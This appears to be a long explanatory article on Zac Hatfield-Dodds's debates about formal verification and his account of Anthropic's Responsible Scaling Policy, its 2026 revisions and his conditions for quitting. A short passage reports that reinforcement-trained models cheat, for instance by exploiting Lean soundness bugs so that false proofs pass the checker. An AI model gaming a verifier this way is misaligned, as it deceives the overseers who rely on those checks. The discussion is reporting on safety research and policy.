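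Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of AI alignment, objected that this was "attacking a strawman". Kosoy wanted a theory built on assumptions about the world and about people, not theorems about particular datasets. Such a theory could show, for example, what makes adversarial attacks possible. Hatfield-Dodds apologised, saying the comment was not meant to apply to every use of theorem-proving, and agreed that formal specification was valuable. They still disagreed on a narrower point. Hatfield-Dodds thought it hopeless to prove that a large learned system like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI, would accept human correction, and didn't think proofs about simpler approximations would carry over. Kosoy expected researchers to design systems that were easier to prove things about.

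A commenter called Maxwell then found a shortcut, which was to set the first layer's weights so low that the computer would round any pixel of 127 or below to zero, and then scale every brighter pixel to exactly one. The rest of the network would receive only zeros and ones. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so changing the last bit can turn 127 into 126 or 128 into 129, but it cannot move a pixel across the threshold. The largest possible change in probability is therefore zero.

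Hatfield-Dodds thought the assumptions were fair and was willing to pay if the method worked, but said it was very different from any safety proof that people care about. Maxwell planned to write the code when there was time. Nobody posted a finished proof or announced a payout in the thread.

The episode partly supports Kosoy, because the problem became tractable once Maxwell was free to redesign the network. It also illustrates Hatfield-Dodds's point about specifications. A specialist in testing software against rules wrote precise terms for the prize, and within one thread someone found a way to meet them without serving their purpose.

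### The unpickable lock

In August 2024, Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed several projects, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would try to make the lock, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or when a lockpicker opened it. Omohundro declined, saying that the projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber, a co-author of the GSAI paper who then ran FAR.Labs, accepted. Hatfield-Dodds put up $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000.

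Goldhaber needs a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, with a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically, and at least three consistent physical copies by the end of 2026. Hatfield-Dodds wins if either is missing. If both exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick the lock. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.

The verified design must allow at least a thousand distinct keys, and the lockpickers must be able to study it in advance. Goldhaber initially questioned the need for three copies, since even one prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock you can make only once isn't practically usable, and that a part might get bent during a picking challenge. If it is unclear whether anyone made the copies, or no credible expert tries the lock, both sides give half their stake to charity. The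 arbiter is Raemon, who helps run the LessWrong forum and expected to defer to a majority vote of its team.

Let p be the probability that Hatfield-Dodds wins. Ignoring neutral outcomes, the expected gain is 1,000p − 10,000(1 − p), which is zero when p = 10/11, or about 91%. Goldhaber breaks even with a 1/11 chance of winning, or about 9%, so accepting the bet didn't require Goldhaber to think the lock likely. Neutral outcomes shift these figures because they would cost Hatfield-Dodds $5,000, assuming that money given to charity counts as a loss. If they had a 5% chance, Hatfield-Dodds would break even with about a 6.4% chance of losing outright.

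Both sides still have to agree on what counts as picking. One commenter asked whether a custom device that works in some surprising mechanical way would count, presumably excluding a robot arm that takes the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another described a key-shaped gadget with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors. Even with the thousand-key minimum, an adjustable key that tried one combination every ten seconds would get through a thousand in under three hours. The specification must therefore either exclude this from the definition of picking or require a lock that resists it.

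The physics needs the same care. In an ordinary lock, a picker can often work on one pin at a time, feeling when each is in place. Five pins with ten possible heights each make 100,000 combinations, but finding the heights one by one takes at most 50 trials. Omohundro suggested separating the part that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that an attacker working on the first part learns nothing about the correct heights. Omohundro also described bump keys, which can be tapped with a mallet to open many front doors. A proof that considered only slow, steady pushing could be valid and still miss that attack.

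Omohundro accepted that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. For the most secure infrastructure, that class would be every agent that obeys the laws of physics. This closes the gap in the definition but makes the proof vastly harder. The bettors instead left the wording to an arbiter and planned to test the result with human experts, which is close to the mixed approach Hatfield-Dodds favours.

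Goldhaber later wrote that the probability of winning had "fallen below 10%", because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. The break-even point is roughly 10%. As of 5 December 2026, nobody had reported a qualifying lock in the discussion of the bet, although someone could have built one without mentioning it there. If nobody tries before the deadline, Hatfield-Dodds will win under the bet's terms, but the result will be better evidence of the field's priorities than of whether such a lock is possible.

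### What cheaper proofs change

Goldhaber, unsure how far progress in AI alone might go, did not concede. In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro had reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years. They therefore advised the field to prepare for future tools rather than spend heavily on building with existing ones.

AI can already write a good deal of verified code. In 2025 Tegmark reported how often AI could write code with a proof that the code met a given formal specification. It succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, which leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver, 44% in Rust, and 27% in Lean, where proofs usually need more explicit steps. Without AI's help, computer-checked proofs could be very slow to write. In 2012, after six years of work, Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished one for the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result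 in algebra whose original proof runs to about 255 pages.

AI that can write proofs greatly weakens one reason for doubting formal verification, its cost. Much software that was once too expensive to verify may now be worth verifying, and the proof for a lock should be cheaper too. But Gonthier's team had a one-line statement to prove, that every finite group of odd order is solvable, and mathematicians had agreed on it decades earlier. Nobody has such a statement for the biology lab. AI can help draft one and search for cases where the draft permits something dangerous, but people still have to decide what to forbid and check the formal model against a real lab.

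Stronger provers also need a more reliable proof checker. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post proposing a wager, warns that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for success, consistently produces models that cheat. In Lean, they could exploit a soundness bug, a flaw that lets the checker accept a proof of something false. OpenAI has reported such bugs to Lean's developers, but according to the post it is unclear whether people found all of them deliberately or models stumbled on some while gaming their training. The post's author expects such cheats to get past a cursory expert review, while a colleague thinks Lean is harder to exploit.

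## Hatfield-Dodds's account of Anthropic's scaling policy and strategy

Hatfield-Dodds wants strong evidence of safety before anyone develops or deploys AI capable of catastrophe. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) governs how the company manages such risks from its models. Hatfield-Dodds has publicly explained the policy since its first version in September 2023, and considers a serious violation of it a reason to quit. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave up a promise to pause, critics asked why that wasn't a reason to quit.

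### The original promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level matched a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they require. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help.

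Some safeguards had to come before training, because someone might steal a dangerous model or the model might escape. ASL-3 required security that would probably stop non-state attackers from stealing the weights. Other safeguards had to come before release, including intensive attempts by experts to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic committed to pause scaling, delay release, or both if its ability to build stronger models grew faster than its ability to meet these requirements.

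If other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". But the company also said it would revise the policy as it learned more, and promised a formal process for doing so.

A pause helps only if tests catch a dangerous model in time, so Anthropic promised to test every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. When a forum user relied on someone else's description of this schedule, Hatfield-Dodds quoted the rule and said that nobody needed to rely on anyone's word because the policy was public.

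Anthropic did not fully keep to the schedule. Its log of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026) lists the shortfalls it reported in October 2024. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged the added risk minimal, and version 2.0 extended the testing interval to six months.

### Company texts and personal comments

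Hatfield-Dodds posts both official Anthropic texts and personal opinions on the forum, and the September 2023 post announcing the policy contains both. Hatfield-Dodds opened it with delight that Anthropic had "formally committed" to the policy. The rest was mostly the company's announcement, in which Anthropic described the commitments as its current best guess and an early iteration, but also said that the system would require a temporary pause in training if safeguards fell behind.

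Hatfield-Dodds also posted *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* and the remarks on the policy that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The company's "Reflections" on the policy followed in May 2024. Jack Clark, then head of Anthropic's policy team, wrote all of one long comment that appears under Hatfield-Dodds's name. Clark was ill on the day it was posted.

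In personal comments from around 2022, Hatfield-Dodds summarized Anthropic's strategy. The company would get as much practice as it could at building safe AI "without making things worse" by advancing capabilities or encouraging a race. It would train models close to the cutting edge, study where safety methods succeeded and failed, try to understand the models' inner workings, and share the results with policymakers. It would also set an example for other labs.

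The example did have some influence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, credits frameworks like the RSP with providing a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. The hope that Anthropic would stay just behind the cutting edge has held up less well, since the company now builds some of the most capable models in the world.

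In 2023 Hatfield-Dodds also published a more general essay, *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*. In 2026, however, Hatfield-Dodds wrote that the world had mostly fallen short of "my 2023-24 hopes for government action on catastrophic risks from AI".

### The charge of racing

In 2025, a long forum post accused Anthropic's leading researchers of acting as "moderate accelerationists" from the start. Several of them had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before founding Anthropic. According to the post, they increased data a hundredfold, parameters a thousandfold and computing power ten-thousandfold in three years. They also published results showing how performance improves with scale, which drew competitors' attention to the same approach. The post's author guessed that OpenAI had brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, and that these researchers had removed most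 of the obstacles.

The researchers had argued that someone else would soon have done the same. The author replied that Google had the technology and held back until ChatGPT appeared. The researchers had also argued that a lead would give them time for safety work, but the author wrote that every paper and demonstration alerted rivals. They had warned, too, of a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep improving while developers wait, so that capabilities later jump all at once. The author replied that anyone racing could say the same. The author also accused Anthropic of competing on capabilities after promising caution, and of lobbying against a Californian proposal to enforce safety rules before any harm occurred.

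Hatfield-Dodds replied that joining Anthropic had seemed an extraordinarily good way to help make AI go well for humanity, and still did. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that many of the post's factual claims were wrong, and that neither Max Tegmark nor Karen Hao, the journalist whose book the post drew on, was a reliable source on Anthropic. Hatfield-Dodds also disagreed with the post about whether the company had published important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. Hatfield-Dodds regretted not having the time or energy for a more detailed response, but strongly disagreed with the post and said they would otherwise have quit and spoken out years earlier.

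Hatfield-Dodds has inside knowledge, so his testimony deserves some weight, but readers can't check it. He did not identify a particular false claim or say how long ChatGPT would have taken without these researchers. The author's own estimate was a guess, though, and other commenters attacked it. An early investor in Anthropic wrote that the company would have raised the money anyway. Another commenter argued that if people who worry about AI risk refuse to build AI, they mainly leave the work to people who don't worry, and slow progress only a little.

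That last argument is close to Hatfield-Dodds's view of careers. In a later comment, Hatfield-Dodds criticised advice to take a "safety role" but not a "capabilities role", and said people should consider all the effects of a job instead. Hatfield-Dodds acknowledged that this is harder and often unpleasant, but said "solving a different easier problem doesn't actually help". The label is indeed an inadequate guide, since a safety researcher can make a dangerous product easier to sell, and an engineer can make one more secure. For the same reason, a job at Anthropic can't be excused by its label. Its effects include any acceleration, which Hatfield-Dodds's reply left out.

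### Conditions for quitting

In the same 2025 discussion, Hatfield-Dodds mentioned having written down conditions for leaving Anthropic. Some dated from before Hatfield-Dodds joined, and others from when a topic such as the RSP came up. Asked what they were, Hatfield-Dodds declined to give a full or exact list but offered a sample:

- concluding that Anthropic was on net bad for the world
- the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) without a good replacement
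- a "severe or willful violation" of the RSP by Anthropic, or the company misleading the public about the policy
- no longer trusting the company's leaders to act with integrity.

Some of Hatfield-Dodds's conditions are hard lines, while others depend on judgement. Hatfield-Dodds also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. Writing this down in advance makes it harder to rationalise staying, but Hatfield-Dodds still decides whether anything has crossed a line.

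The LTBT is a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic who can appoint a majority of the company's board. A commenter doubted that it provided much oversight, because the trustees had been slow to appoint directors, had chosen people without enough expertise in AI safety, and probably deferred to the company's leaders. Hatfield-Dodds called it "simply false" that the leaders controlled appointments. The trust's shares carry the right to choose the majority, and it would be extremely difficult to remove that right without the trustees' consent. The trustees also received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. Hatfield-Dodds, who had spent about a decade on nonprofit boards and the committees that appointed them, was frustrated that critics seemed not to know how such bodies normally work.

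The commenter accepted that the trust had the formal power but asked whether it would ever use it. Hatfield-Dodds's reply about shares doesn't answer that question, and normal board practice may be too weak for a company building potentially catastrophic technology. The commenter had suggested giving the trust its own staff and a direct source of information inside the company. In April 2026, version 3.2 of the RSP moved slightly in this direction by requiring regular briefings for the trustees and letting them request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

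### What version 3.0 changed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, ended that unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

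Anthropic argues in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it may change, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether the models' benefits justify those risks. In these reports, the company may use marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that its models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Anthropic had rejected much the same reasoning in the 2023 footnote.

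### Updating a policy and violating it

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. He said they had contrasted it with vaguer promises not to advance AI capabilities and had told him to hold Anthropic to the RSP. Habryka thinks a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

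In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for honesty and said breaking commitments officially showed more integrity than silently breaking them later. But he wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

In the thread about the conditions for quitting, another critic asked Hatfield-Dodds what would count as a willful violation of the RSP if Anthropic was predictably going to change it once it became too costly. Hatfield-Dodds answered that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions", and considered version 3 a better response to the present situation, in which governments had been disappointing and several competitors had made only minimal safety commitments. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that the problem with version 2 was that following it "would not actually lead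 to good outcomes", not that it was costly. A bad enough update might still lead Hatfield-Dodds to conclude that Anthropic was net bad or its leaders untrustworthy, but this one did not.

Hatfield-Dodds didn't say what those bad outcomes would have been. An Anthropic colleague who advised on the policy gave a fuller argument in a personal post. The company expected that within two years its models might need protection against theft by states. The colleague saw no plausible way to provide that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be the same. An impossible standard also distorted the company's assessments, because staff knew what would follow if they declared that a model had crossed a threshold.

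The colleague also wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. The people who came up with the idea had suggested early on that companies include an escape clause in case less careful rivals pressed ahead. But Anthropic could have put a clear escape clause in its main commitment, and Habryka said the employees he spoke to had never described that commitment as depending on what other companies did.

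The argument is that a long pause would be bad for the world because Anthropic would fall behind and less careful companies would lead. That follows only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier does more good than harm, so anyone who accepts the racing charge will also reject this defence of version 3.

### Five acts that would count

Hatfield-Dodds did answer the critic's request for examples, naming five acts that would be willful or serious violations. The rules behind them are all still in version 3.4, though some are firmer than others:

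- **Going ahead on a marginal-risk argument without approval from the board and the LTBT.** Section 3.4(5) still requires both approvals when such an argument plays a major role in the decision.
- **Breaking the "Anthropic in the lead" commitments.** Appendix A still requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead.
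- **Knowingly putting misleading content in a risk report.** Hatfield-Dodds cited no clause. Section 3.2 says Anthropic intends the reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", which is softer than a prohibition.
- **Removing too much from the reports that outside reviewers see.** Section 3.6.2 permits only redactions needed to obey the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. Full outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information, or if the LTBT asks for it.
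- **Retaliating against someone who reports noncompliance.** Hatfield-Dodds cited section 4(3), but the protection is now in 4(4), probably because version 3.2 added the clause on briefing the trustees.

The second item is what remains of the promise to pause, and it depends on the term "highly capable". A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach twice its previous rate, plausibly because of that automation. If effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double speed. Version 3.1 clarified that the doubling applies to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 added that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been much slower without AI's help.

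*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met it. Appendix A covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the filing brings the commitment closer to applying. But the commitment also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and Anthropic itself judges whether that evidence exists. Under a second commitment, if competitors will soon have such models and all of them can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic must match them or delay.

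Neither commitment stops Anthropic from pausing for other reasons, as version 3.1 made explicit. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that at the end of November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on developers holding it back at signs of trouble, whether by choice or because the law requires it. The pause is evidence that Anthropic is sometimes willing to slow down on its own. It doesn't restore the old promise, because the company's leaders still decide when to pause and resume.

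The five examples make Hatfield-Dodds's condition more specific, but the policy's amendment clause weakens it. The board must consult the LTBT before changing the RSP but doesn't need its approval. In principle, Anthropic could remove the rule on marginal risk and proceed the next day without the trustees' approval. By Hatfield-Dodds's distinction, that would count as an update. The safeguards would then be the trustees' power over the board and Hatfield-Dodds's willingness to leave over a bad update.

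### The unanswered objection and the limits on engagement

Another commenter pointed out that the condition has a second half, about misleading the public. This commenter guessed that most people had understood the RSP to mean "we won't do this", without the exception that Anthropic could do it after publicly changing its mind, and said the company could easily have corrected them. On this argument, Hatfield-Dodds had to accept that Anthropic had met the condition, show that the public had understood the promise correctly, or explain why nobody should have expected the promise to last.

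Hatfield-Dodds had not answered this by 21 September 2026. In 2025, a commenter had made a similar point, saying that the leadership had left a convenient and well-known misconception about the RSP uncorrected. Hatfield-Dodds's reply addressed only the LTBT.

The objection is a good one. Anyone who read the 2023 policy knew that its levels and tests would change, but the pause was its central promise, and little in the text suggested that Anthropic would drop it because competitors had not made the same promise. Whether Anthropic willfully misled people depends on what its leaders expected at the time and what they let employees tell outsiders, so the published policies aren't enough to decide the question.

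Hatfield-Dodds has given several reasons for saying little. One is Anthropic's confidentiality policy, which Hatfield-Dodds endorses and cited in early 2026 when declining to comment on an apparently internal message. In the same comment, which seems to predate version 3.0, Hatfield-Dodds reported still trusting the leadership and thinking the company good for the world on net. Another reason is that loose paraphrases of Hatfield-Dodds's statements had caused problems before and were "a strong disincentive from any public engagement", so Hatfield-Dodds has asked people to describe the statements carefully.

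In a reply about version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Hatfield-Dodds promised to read concrete suggestions for improving the policy and to argue inside Anthropic for any that seemed right, but thought further public discussion was unlikely to be worth the effort.
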